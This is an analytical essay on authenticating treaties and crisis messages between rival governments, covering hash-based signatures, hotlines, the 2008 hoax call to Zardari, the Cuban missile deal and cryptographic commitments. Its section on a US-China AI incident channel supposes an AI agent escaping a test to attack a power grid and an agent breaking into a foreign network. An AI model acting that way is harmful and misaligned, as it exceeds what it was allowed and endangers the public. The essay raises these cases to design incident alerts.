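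American agencies had issued their own warnings on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three of them said jointly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA (2026) called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to list every digital signature they depend on. Both descriptions can be true if the attacks are still too expensive to use widely but are likely to become cheaper.

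The NSA also tried to slow the research itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. The statement of 5 December mentions no pause. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, refers to a later Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown. The press accounts agree that the agency intervened but leave it unclear whether the companies were free to refuse.

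For an agreement between rivals, the secrecy may matter more than the weaknesses. The US government knows which algorithms the findings affect, while other governments have to guess. A Chinese official who had to sign with ECDSA could reasonably worry that American intelligence might one day forge his signature. China could also use that worry to disown a real promise by claiming that the NSA had forged it. The US government could hardly refute the claim without revealing what it knew, much as it could not vouch for the Zimmermann telegram without exposing British codebreakers. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, which would help here too because foreign governments are more likely to believe them than the NSA.

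### Renewing old signatures

An archive can keep a digital signature convincing after its algorithm fails if it adds a new timestamp beforehand. The archive uses a current hash function to hash the agreement, the original signatures and the old timestamps together, then gets the result timestamped with a stronger algorithm. Decades later, a reader can work back from the newest timestamp to the original signatures and check that each layer was added while the one beneath it was still secure.

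A depositary, a university or a neutral state can, without either government's cooperation, renew the evidence for a promise that one of the signatories would rather let expire. But a single missed renewal can break the chain, and an archive that learns of a weakness only after someone has exploited it will renew the evidence too late. The weaknesses that companies and governments were keeping secret in December 2026 are a good reason to renew early. Several archives in different countries should renew the evidence independently.

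Signing equipment must also be able to run new algorithms. The NSA warned that signature algorithms built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, and advised buyers to insist on enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Otto's report makes a similar case for being able to change algorithms quickly rather than relying on any one of them.

Hash-based signatures should need replacing least often. In the simplest version, which dates from the 1970s, the signer creates 256 pairs of random secret numbers and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers as the public key. The agreement's own hash has 256 bits. To sign the agreement, the signer reveals one number from the matching pair for each bit, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the public key. To sign a different agreement, a forger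 would need about 128 numbers that the signer never revealed, and could find them only by reversing the hash function.

Each of these keys is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the secret numbers. SLH-DSA can sign many times because it joins a vast number of small keys in a tree with a single public key at the top. It suits treaties well because the file's hash and the public log already depend on hash functions, so a government that adds it mostly doesn't have to trust a second kind of mathematics, as it would with a lattice signature. Signing with both would protect against a mistake in either design.

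Governments should also keep a paper original. It can include the full text, the file's hash, both public keys and handwritten signatures. Each capital can hold one copy, and a depositary can hold a third. A forger would then have to fake the paper as well as the digital signature and log entry, so a stolen key would not be enough. Paper can also be read without software, and archives hold treaties that are still legible after centuries.

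The paper and digital originals of an agreement can contradict each other, as two language versions can, so the agreement should state which one prevails. The digital file should settle disputes over wording, because any change to it is immediately detectable, unless the dispute is over whether someone stole a signing key, in which case the parties should rely on the paper.

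## How can a crisis message be authenticated in minutes?

A government that receives a threat or a reassurance during a crisis may have only minutes to decide whether it is genuine, while archivists can spend weeks authenticating a treaty. Accepting a forged message or dismissing a real one can be dangerous.

### The call to President Zardari

Late on 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against the supposed culprits. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert, and fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition. A senior security official talked of moving tens of thousands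 of soldiers from the Afghan border to the Indian border. The alarm lasted nearly 24 hours.

Pakistan's procedure for such calls required staff to write down what the caller wanted and his number, check with the foreign ministry and the high commission, and only then ring back. Because of the tension, senior aides skipped these steps and put the caller through. He also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American checks stopped him.

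Pakistan's government at first defended its staff. The information minister, Sherry Rehman, said the staff had verified the call and that caller ID showed an official number at India's foreign ministry, but she avoided saying whether the caller was Mukherjee (Dawn, 2008). The next day Mukherjee (2008) denied making the call in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*. He said he had last spoken to Zardari in May and had telephoned only one Pakistani leader since the attack, the foreign minister Shah Mahmood Qureshi. He was troubled that Pakistan could think of "acting on the basis of such a hoax call".

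Mukherjee had an obvious reason to deny a real threat, but other evidence supports him. A diplomat who knew about the calls told Reuters that Dawn's story was true, according to RFE/RL. Leaked American cables are better evidence, because diplomats wrote them before the affair became public. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* quotes two of them. One, from 30 November, mentions hoax calls to the State Department's operations centre. In the other, the US ambassador concluded that Mukherjee "did not in fact" phone Zardari.

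Rice's memoir, however, traces the panic to Mukherjee's real conversation with Qureshi, according to Oneindia's *Post-26/11, Mukherjee's words rattled Pakistan* (2011). Mukherjee told her that he had said Pakistan was leaving India no choice but to go to war, and that Qureshi had taken this the wrong way. Qureshi publicly described the conversation as cordial. The hoax call and the real conversation took place on the same evening, so each may have made the other more alarming. The hoax almost certainly happened, but it may not have caused the alert by itself.

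A year later, investigators named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. According to Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, he used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card. He had first rung Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. The Indian operator began verifying the call and promised that the minister would ring back. The investigators concluded that the call from the Indian ministry's number, which Rehman had cited as proof, was India checking on that first call. Pakistan's military spokesman doubted part of their account, but if it is right, India's attempt to verify the caller made his hoax more believable in Islamabad.

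Sheikh needed only to sound plausible. A caller today could also clone the minister's voice, as an impostor did with Marco Rubio's, so staff have even more reason to check who is calling.

### A line for text

The United States and the Soviet Union had built a better channel 45 years earlier. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from Nikita Khrushchev. By the time they had drafted a reply, a tougher message had arrived. The two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) the following June and opened a direct line between the capitals on 30 August.

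The hotline between Washington and Moscow, often pictured as a red telephone, carried only text, partly because people can mishear or misinterpret speech. Each government wrote in its own language and the recipient translated the message, so translators could check the original if a phrase looked odd. This required teleprinters that printed the other side's alphabet, so the United States gave the Soviet Union four sets with Latin letters and received four sets with Cyrillic.

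Each side also prepared long paper tapes of random characters for encrypting its messages, and its embassy delivered matching tapes to the other capital. The sender's machine combined each letter of the message with the next character on the tape, and the receiver's machine used the matching tape to undo this. Operators used each stretch of tape only once. If an impostor without a tape tapped into the cable, anything they sent would come out as gibberish.

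One-time tapes are better at showing who sent a message than at showing that no one altered it. Suppose the machine moves each letter along the alphabet by the number of places on the tape. An intruder who controls the cable but has never seen the tape might correctly guess that four encrypted letters stand for WEST. If the intruder then moves the first letter forward eight places and the second back four, the receiver's machine will print EAST. A digital signature would expose the change.

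Operators tested the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain on even hours, and the Soviets sent Chekhov on odd ones. The tests helped staff notice faults quickly and learn what normal traffic looked like. They also had a backup radio circuit, which was prudent because a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable.

In 1971, eight years after the line opened, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which went into service in 1978. Under the Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America and the Soviet Union, they kept the one-time tapes. They also agreed for the first time that some events required an immediate message, including any accidental or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of war.

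Fax machines followed in 1986 so that leaders could send maps and drawings. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* describes the new security device, which combined each fax with random data from a floppy disk. Operators coordinated transmissions over their own text link, and a printer kept a copy of everything they typed. In 2008 the two countries moved to a computer network with email and chat.

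Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in November 2024 that the old hotline between Moscow and Washington was no longer active (The Star, *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now*, 2024). He said the presidents had a newer protected channel with a video option but had not used it lately. Video is safe from impostors only if the two ends authenticate each other with secret keys, because a familiar face is now weak evidence of who is calling.

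### Messages with a fixed form

A leaders' hotline is for emergencies, but most messages between nuclear rivals are routine. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry, to exchange the notifications that arms treaties require. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. The two sides later exchanged more than 25,000 messages under New START alone. American staff are on duty at all hours, and someone tests the line every two hours.

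*The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on more than three dozen message formats for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A fixed format leaves translators little room for error and makes a missing or misplaced entry easy to spot. But a forger who had seen a real message could copy its format, so the centres still need secure lines.

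On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message was unscheduled, but he sent it over a line that Russian officers used every day.

In 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the early warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had sent it through the Russian risk reduction centre. They are probably right, though Gottemoeller negotiated New START, which used that system, and so has reason to think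 well of it. This near miss involved no forgery. A government can authenticate every message it receives and still fail to pass one to the officers who need it.

The centres still operate, although the treaties that generated much of their traffic have collapsed. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reported that Russia sent more than 1,000 messages a year until it suspended New START, and that American officials then expected the total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. The tests continued after the suspension. The Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications* reported that, on the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restart high-level military contacts that had stopped in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that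 would give the American centre a basis in law, and notes that Russian officials still say they are committed to crisis communication and to giving notice of missile launches.

### Phones that ring unanswered

The recorded failures in crisis communication between Washington and Beijing have been unanswered or refused calls, not forged messages. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, US diplomats struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to take their calls. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a hotline in November 2007. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Washington had used such a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing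 refused.

Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the leadership decides on a position. Beijing has also shown displeasure by refusing to take calls, as it openly did over the balloon. Better cryptography would solve neither problem. Frequent low-level tests might help, because answering a routine message needs no political decision, and the same officer would be at the desk when an urgent one arrived.

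### What the AI incident channel still lacks

Little is public about how the AI incident channel will work. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, first proposed on 20 September that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The final texts did not include even this loose threshold, under which each government would have decided for itself which incidents counted.

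By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Neither government has published a message format or a method of authentication. They may have settled these details in private, and they would have good reason to keep some secret, such as codes and terminal locations. But the officials and companies who have to report incidents need to know the message format and the alert threshold.

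A workable alert format could be short, giving the name of the office sending it, the time, the kind of AI system, what the system has done, whether it is still running, and what the sender wants the other side to do or avoid doing. Each alert would also need a time for the next update and a serial number, so that the receiver could tell if one had gone missing. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an accident during one capital's working day will usually happen at night in the other. Both ends need staff around the clock for this reason.

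An AI company will often be the first to learn that one of its agents has broken into a foreign network, so it must know which official to call to get an alert into the channel. The receiving government must then get the alert to the people defending that network before they decide that a foreign government is attacking. Norway's rocket notice was sent but did not reach the people who needed it in time.

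The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries could overlap with the AI channel. If a Chinese AI agent disabled an American radar, one Chinese office might send an alert through the AI channel while another called the Pentagon. The messages would be reassuring if they matched but could look like deception if they differed. The governments should decide in advance which office speaks first and give both messages the same incident number.

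CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, would connect the leaders of several nuclear states instead of just two. It would carry short text messages over a network that keeps working when the internet fails. Its designers favour simple, open hardware and software that every government can inspect. This would suit Washington and Beijing, since neither would trust equipment from the other that it could not inspect. The Soviet Union did buy encryption equipment for the hotline from the United States, but the hotline's security depended on random tapes that Moscow could make for itself.

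The main obstacle to a shared system is probably political. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States proposed nuclear crisis communication among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but said in May 2026 that the proposal had not yet won consensus.

### Five ways to check a message

The times below are rough estimates for governments that have staff on duty.

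| Method | Time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line | Seconds | An intruder takes over a terminal, or nobody answers |
| Shared codes | Under a minute | Someone steals the codes or relays them between two calls |
| Signed message | Seconds to check, minutes to approve | Someone steals the key or resends an old message |
| Call-back on a second route | 5 to 15 minutes | The right official is away, or the same intruder controls both routes |
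| Confirmation through embassies | An hour to several days | Diplomats pass on a mistake |

Two governments can authenticate calls with a shared secret list of codes. The official who receives a call reads out one entry, and the caller has to give the matching answer. An impostor without the list can still succeed by calling both governments at once. When Washington asks for the answer to entry 47, the impostor asks Beijing the same question and passes the reply back. Computers can prevent this by calculating a code from the shared secret and the full text of the message, so the code doesn't work for any other text.

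A code made with a shared secret can authenticate a message only to the government that receives it. Washington and Beijing both hold the secret, so either could have produced the code, and neither can use it to prove to an ally or a court what the other sent. A digital signature can prove this, because only the sender has the signing key. Some officials may prefer the shared code because they can be franker in a message that the other side cannot prove they sent. A signature is better for an incident alert, because if the sender later denied having given a warning, the receiver could show the signed text.

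A signature stays valid forever, so someone who recorded a genuine message in June saying "the system is shut down" could send it again during a crisis in November, and the signature would still pass. To prevent this, the sender should include the time, the serial number and the incident number in the text it signs.

Officials calling back should use a number from their own directory. Dawn's description of Pakistan's procedure ends with a call to "the given number", which could have connected staff back to the impostor if the foreign ministry had not checked it first. The call-back's route should also overlap as little as possible with the original call's. A satellite telephone is little help if both calls pass through the same hacked switchboard in the ministry.

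India's response to the 2008 hoax shows how embassies can add to the confusion. The Hindu reports that on 1 December an Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. India's national security adviser denied this later that day, but the official did not correct herself until 3 December. The US ambassador suspected an innocent mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared notes in case Zardari rang, and the official may have assumed that the two men had talked. Checking her identity and the channel would not have caught the error, because both were genuine.

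These methods work best together, and officials can start them at the same time. The duty officer can check the signature while a colleague places the call-back and a third person alerts the embassy. If they waited for each check to fail before starting the next, they would lose most of an hour.

### When to believe a reassurance

Suppose an AI agent is attacking the American power grid, and Washington receives a message in Beijing's name. It says that the agent escaped from a test, that engineers are shutting it down, and that Washington should not retaliate. If Washington rejects a genuine message, it may retaliate for an accident. If it accepts a forged one, it may lower its defences during a deliberate attack. Suppose the first mistake does 10 units of harm and the second does 40.

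Let *p* be the chance that the message is forged. Accepting it has an expected cost of 40*p*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). Accepting is better when:

40*p* < 10(1 − *p*), or 50*p* < 10, or *p* < 0.2

So Washington should accept the message if the chance of forgery is below 20 per cent. More generally, the threshold is the harm from rejecting a real message divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from accepting a forged one. Officials will not have exact figures in a crisis, but they can discuss beforehand which mistake would be worse and by roughly how much.

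For a threat, the calculation can instead favour acting on a message that is probably fake. If dismissing a real threat does 40 units of harm and believing a false one does 10, officials should act unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that the threat is fake. This may be why a Pakistani official defended the 2008 alert by telling Dawn that "it was not possible to take any chances". It also makes threats attractive to hoaxers, who need to be only slightly believable. But believing a false threat may do far more than 10 units of harm, because the other side can see the alert and respond with its own.

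A call-back can change whether Washington accepts a message. Assume that nobody answers 5 per cent of the time, and that an impostor fakes the confirmation for 2 per cent of forged messages. Otherwise the right official answers and truthfully confirms or denies the message. If Washington initially puts the chance of forgery at 30 per cent, it would reject the message without a call-back. A confirmation lowers that chance to about 0.9 per cent, so Washington should accept the message. If nobody answers, Washington has learned nothing about whether the message is forged and should still reject it.

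Waiting is also risky, since the agent may still be damaging the grid. The last column counts each minute of delay as a loss of 0.5.

| Chance of forgery | Best choice without a call-back | Expected cost | Expected cost with a call-back | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Accept | 0.4 | 0.03 | Under 1 minute |
| 10% | Accept | 4 | 0.28 | 7 minutes |
| 30% | Reject | 7 | 0.59 | 13 minutes |
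| 60% | Reject | 4 | 0.68 | 7 minutes |

The call-back is most useful when the chance of forgery is near the threshold, where officials are least sure what to do. If that chance were 20 per cent, they could wait about 15 minutes before the delay outweighed the benefit of checking. An hour-long confirmation through an embassy would cause a loss of 30 from delay, far more than it could prevent.

Calling back to check a message is much less useful if the other side often doesn't answer. If half of calls went unanswered and the message had a 30 per cent chance of being forged, the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 13 minutes to between six and seven. Beijing's habit of not answering would therefore make its genuine reassurances harder to believe.

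Officials often don't have to choose between fully trusting a message and dismissing it. While they wait for the call-back, they can delay retaliation without lowering any defences, and they can disconnect the parts of the grid under attack. Steps that are easy to reverse limit the harm from trusting a forged message or dismissing a real one, and they allow time for a slower check.

### Genuine messages that are false

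If every check succeeds, Washington knows that the message came from Beijing, but Beijing may be lying. A state that had launched the attack deliberately would have a strong reason to call it an accident, and it could sign that statement with its real key. The sender may also be honest but misinformed. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, that Moscow would put no offensive missiles in Cuba. Kennedy had no doubt about who was speaking to him, but Dobrynin's own government had not told him about the missiles.

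An AI company could mislead its government in the same way by playing down an accident to protect its business, and the government would then pass on the company's account in good faith. The receiver can check some claims against events. If Beijing says it shut the agent down at 14.20, the attack on the grid should stop at about that time. If the attack continues, the signature is no reason to keep believing the message.

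## How can a secret understanding be proved later?

Some leaders will make a promise only if the other side cannot prove it. A president may be willing to give up a weapon to end a crisis, or to hold back an AI model that a rival fears, as long as allies and voters don't find out. The other government must then accept a promise without a record or get no promise.

### The missiles in Turkey

On the evening of 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from the island. Dobrynin asked about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. According to Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Kennedy answered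 that the president was ready to remove those too and needed four or five months, but could say nothing about it in public because NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there and a unilateral trade would split the alliance.

Nikita Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. He also put the bargain over Turkey in a private letter, which Dobrynin delivered on 29 October. Kennedy handed it back the following afternoon. Dobrynin reported in his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) that Kennedy said nobody knew "where and when such letters can surface" and that this one could ruin his career. Kennedy gave his word instead and named two officials who would confirm the deal. Dobrynin took the letter back, partly because he thought refusing would weaken the promise.

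Robert Kennedy's account of the meeting contradicts Dobrynin's. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he told Dean Rusk that he had ruled out any deal over Turkey and that Dobrynin had accepted this. Rusk had suggested the offer himself, so Kennedy probably wrote the memo to create a record rather than to inform him. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) reports that President Kennedy also told three former presidents by telephone that he had refused such a trade, and that his secret taping system recorded the calls. A historian with only these American records would have concluded that there was no deal, even though all of the records are genuine.

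The United States took down its last Jupiter missile in Turkey on 24 April 1963, almost six months after the promise, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that collects declassified documents. The removal proved little, because Washington presented it as modernisation and sent submarines with newer missiles to the Mediterranean. The defence secretary refused to tell the Pentagon lawyer who ran the operation why he had been given the job.

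Khrushchev's memoirs described the trade in 1974, but former American officials kept denying it. In January 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's former speechwriter, admitted at a conference in Moscow that he had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir and cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal. The Russian archives later released Dobrynin's cables. Sorensen's admission is especially convincing because it embarrassed him and contradicted his own side's story. With only the cables, historians would have had a Soviet account that the American side denied.

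If Washington had kept the missiles in Turkey, Moscow's only evidence of the promise would have been its own ambassador's reports and a letter that the Americans had refused to accept. Even complaining would have been risky. In an account reproduced by the National Security Archive, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled that Robert Kennedy had orders to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it. Khrushchev could accept these terms because the Jupiters were obsolete and the president already wanted to remove them. A government would take a much bigger risk if it accepted an unprovable promise that the other side had strong reasons to break, such as a promise to stop training a valuable AI system.

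### What Moscow heard in 1990

In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, went to Moscow to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev that a united Germany should belong to NATO. Each side took its own notes, but the two did not agree on a common text. The Soviet notes are in *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), and the American notes are in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990).

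| | Soviet notes | American notes, as released |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's assurance | "not an inch of NATO's present military jurisdiction will spread in an eastern direction" | "no extension of NATO's jurisdiction for forces of NATO one inch to the east" |
| Gorbachev on widening NATO's zone | "not acceptable" | Missing |
| Baker's reply | "We agree with that" | Missing |

The State Department removed passages before releasing its notes, so the American note-taker may well have recorded the missing exchange. Baker repeated Gorbachev's remark in a letter to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Historians therefore mostly agree about the words, but disagree about which territory Baker meant and whether he was making a promise.

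Kramer (2009), in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, argues that Baker and Gorbachev were discussing only East Germany. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact still existed, and none of its members was asking to join NATO. The treaty on German unification that followed in September kept foreign NATO troops out of the former East Germany but did not cover the rest of eastern Europe. Gorbachev said in 2014 that nobody had discussed NATO expansion in those years, according to Just Security's *A NATO Promise Not to Enlarge?*, whose author belonged to Baker's delegation. But when Kramer quotes Gorbachev's remark about NATO's zone, he inserts "to the GDR" (East Germany) in brackets, which is his interpretation and does not appear in the Soviet notes.

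On the other reading, the West gave Moscow good reason to expect that NATO would not expand. Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, found "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security" in documents from five countries. BAKS (2018), a German government academy for security policy, reports that they also argue that in early 1990 Western leaders considered admitting eastern European states and rejected the idea. If so, the subject was less remote than Kramer suggests. Washington Monthly's *How America's Broken Promises May Lead to a New Cold War* (2022) goes further, calling Baker's words a pledge and arguing that nothing in the transcript shows he was only suggesting an idea.

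The transcript contains signs of this. In both sets of notes, Baker said there might be a better way, and later told Gorbachev he need not answer yet. Gorbachev replied that he could not give a conclusion. According to Russia Matters, most scholars now accept that he never obtained a promise to freeze NATO's borders, and they are probably right. He could still have come away believing the Americans had no plans to move the alliance east.

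Russian officials have complained since the 1990s that the West broke a promise not to expand NATO, and Vladimir Putin has used the complaint to help justify his war in Ukraine. For more than a decade, both sides argued mainly from memoirs because governments kept many of the documents closed. If the 1990 treaty had included a sentence on whether other countries could join NATO, that sentence would have settled the dispute.

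### Six assurances in three versions

In July 1982 the United States was negotiating with Beijing over American arms sales to Taiwan. To reassure Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, the State Department cabled talking points to its unofficial representative in Taipei, who delivered them on 14 July. The points listed things that Washington had not agreed to, such as a date for ending the sales, and Washington asked Chiang to keep them secret. In August the department sent a second cable with a reworded list, which Taiwan could publish as long as it did not mention President Reagan. The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, has published both cables.

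For nearly 38 years the only official text open to the public was a third version, which a State Department official had included in his testimony to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026), members of the House introduced resolutions in seven Congresses during that time that cited a promise never to formally recognise Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan. None of the three versions contains that promise. A false promise can therefore enter official documents without a forger when nobody can look up the real text.

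Washington declassified the cables in 2020 in response to what it called Chinese threats to the island, Hong Kong Free Press reported in *US signals strengthening of relations with Taiwan* (2020). The cables show that Reagan had authorised the assurances, but their wording is not fully consistent. According to the first, the United States had not agreed to take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan, while the second has it not altering its position, without stating what that position was. Most of the assurances are also in the past tense, so "We have not agreed" describes the talks of 1982 and is not a promise about later ones. A bill before Congress would combine the three versions into one.

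Taiwan got its proof because Washington, which had made the promise, chose to open its files. Taiwan could not have forced it to, and a sceptic could still suspect that officials had written or edited the cables in 2020. A government can now rule out that kind of suspicion in advance without revealing anything.

### Fixing a text without showing it

A cryptographic commitment is a published number that fixes a secret text now and lets its holder prove the text later. A government could make one as follows:

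1. It writes the text and generates a random number of 256 bits.
2. It joins the two in one file, computes the file's hash and publishes the hash in a public log, which records the date.
3. It keeps the text and the random number secret.
4. If a dispute arises, it reveals both, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the text. Suppose a government commits to its answer on whether it will pause a training run by publishing only the hash of "yes" or "no". Anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Longer texts are also at risk if most of their wording is predictable. A spy who has seen a draft agreement and lacks only the limit on the number of chips could try a million possible limits on an ordinary computer in seconds or minutes. With the random number included, the spy would also have to guess that number, which has 2²⁵⁶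 possible values.

The random number needs a fixed length so that a cheat can't move the boundary between it and the text. Otherwise, a cheat could later claim that a file made from "The limit is 100" and a random number beginning 0583 was made from "The limit is 1000" and a random number beginning 583. A government also needs to keep safe copies of both the text and the number, because it can't prove the understanding if it loses either.

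Like any log entry, a cryptographic commitment proves only that the text existed by a certain date, not that the other government agreed to it. A dishonest government could also commit to two contradictory texts and later reveal whichever suited it.

The two governments can largely solve both problems by signing the text first, then hashing the text, the signatures and the random number together. Until someone opens the commitment, the public sees a number that doesn't reveal the parties or the subject. Afterwards, the public can check the wording, both signatures and the latest date the text could have been signed. But either government can open the commitment without asking the other. Robert Kennedy refused the letter because he worried that a Soviet copy might surface, and he would have had the same reason to refuse this method.

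### Opening a list one entry at a time

The holder of a simple commitment has to reveal the whole text to prove any part of it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) presents a commitment that a state can open in stages. In its example, the United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would show American bombers where to strike if the talks collapsed.

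In this scheme, North Korea divides its map into a grid of 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next. It makes a separate commitment for every point, either to the details of a site or to the fact that nothing is there. The random number in each commitment makes the two kinds look alike. North Korea then combines all the commitments in a tree of hashes, as in a public log, and publishes only the root. Because the tree has 18 levels, North Korea can open one point by revealing that entry and 18 hashes, which disclose nothing about the other points.

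Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors. North Korea cannot have made the entry before it received that number or after it published the root, so both sides know roughly when it made the declaration. An entry can contain a further commitment, so North Korea could first reveal that a point holds a storage site and wait until just before an inspection to disclose the number of warheads.

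If the United States suspects a hidden site, it sends the coordinates and North Korea reveals its entry for that location. Inspectors can wait their turn to visit a site that is on the list, but they make a special visit if the entry records nothing there. If they found warheads, North Korea could not claim that it had already declared them.

Inspectors are essential because a state can commit to a false list as easily as to a true one. They learn most if they choose the sites at random. If a tenth of the declared sites have false entries, 20 random inspections have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Philippe and colleagues think North Korea may prefer to choose the order itself, which would let it show the sites with true entries first.

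*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Daniil Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to weapons that move. Each time a warhead changes place or status, its owner makes a new commitment linked to the previous one, so the owner cannot rewrite the warhead's history. The owner also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the hidden entry obeys the treaty's rules without revealing it. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so it stays secure if either kind fails. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

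Governments could adapt the escrow to a confidential list of AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register of sites that use more than one megawatt of power, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government may not want to give a rival this register, because it would help saboteurs and show what the country's companies had bought. The government could instead commit to the whole register at the start and reveal entries as the agreement progressed.

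On a grid as fine as the North Korean one, the mainland United States would have about 5.2 million points and need a 23-level tree. A single point in northern Virginia might cover several data centres, so each entry would have to list every building. The first layer of an entry could give the address, owner and power supply, and the second could give the number and type of chips. The second layer would usually be the more valuable secret, because satellites can photograph large buildings.

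Companies buy and move chips all the time, so the government would have to publish a new root perhaps every three months. The two sides would also need to limit challenges, because even an answer of "nothing here" reveals information, and a rival that could ask about every point would soon have the complete map. Most of the data would come from private companies, so a government could honestly commit to a false figure.

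### When a signature makes a leak provable

Robert Kennedy's worry about the letter applies even more to a digitally signed text, because its signer cannot plausibly call a stolen copy a forgery.

Emails can carry evidence of their authenticity that their writers never chose to create. Mail servers automatically add a signature called DKIM to outgoing messages so that the receiving server can spot forged senders, and the signature stays in the message after that check. In October 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some Democrats suggested that the emails might have been doctored. The security researcher Robert Graham then checked the DKIM signature on one of the disputed messages and found it valid.

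In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed that Google regularly publish its old DKIM secret keys. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old email, so a valid signature would no longer prove much about a leaked email. This protects only messages stolen after the key is published. A thief who already has a message can log its hash before the key's release, and so prove that the signature predates it.

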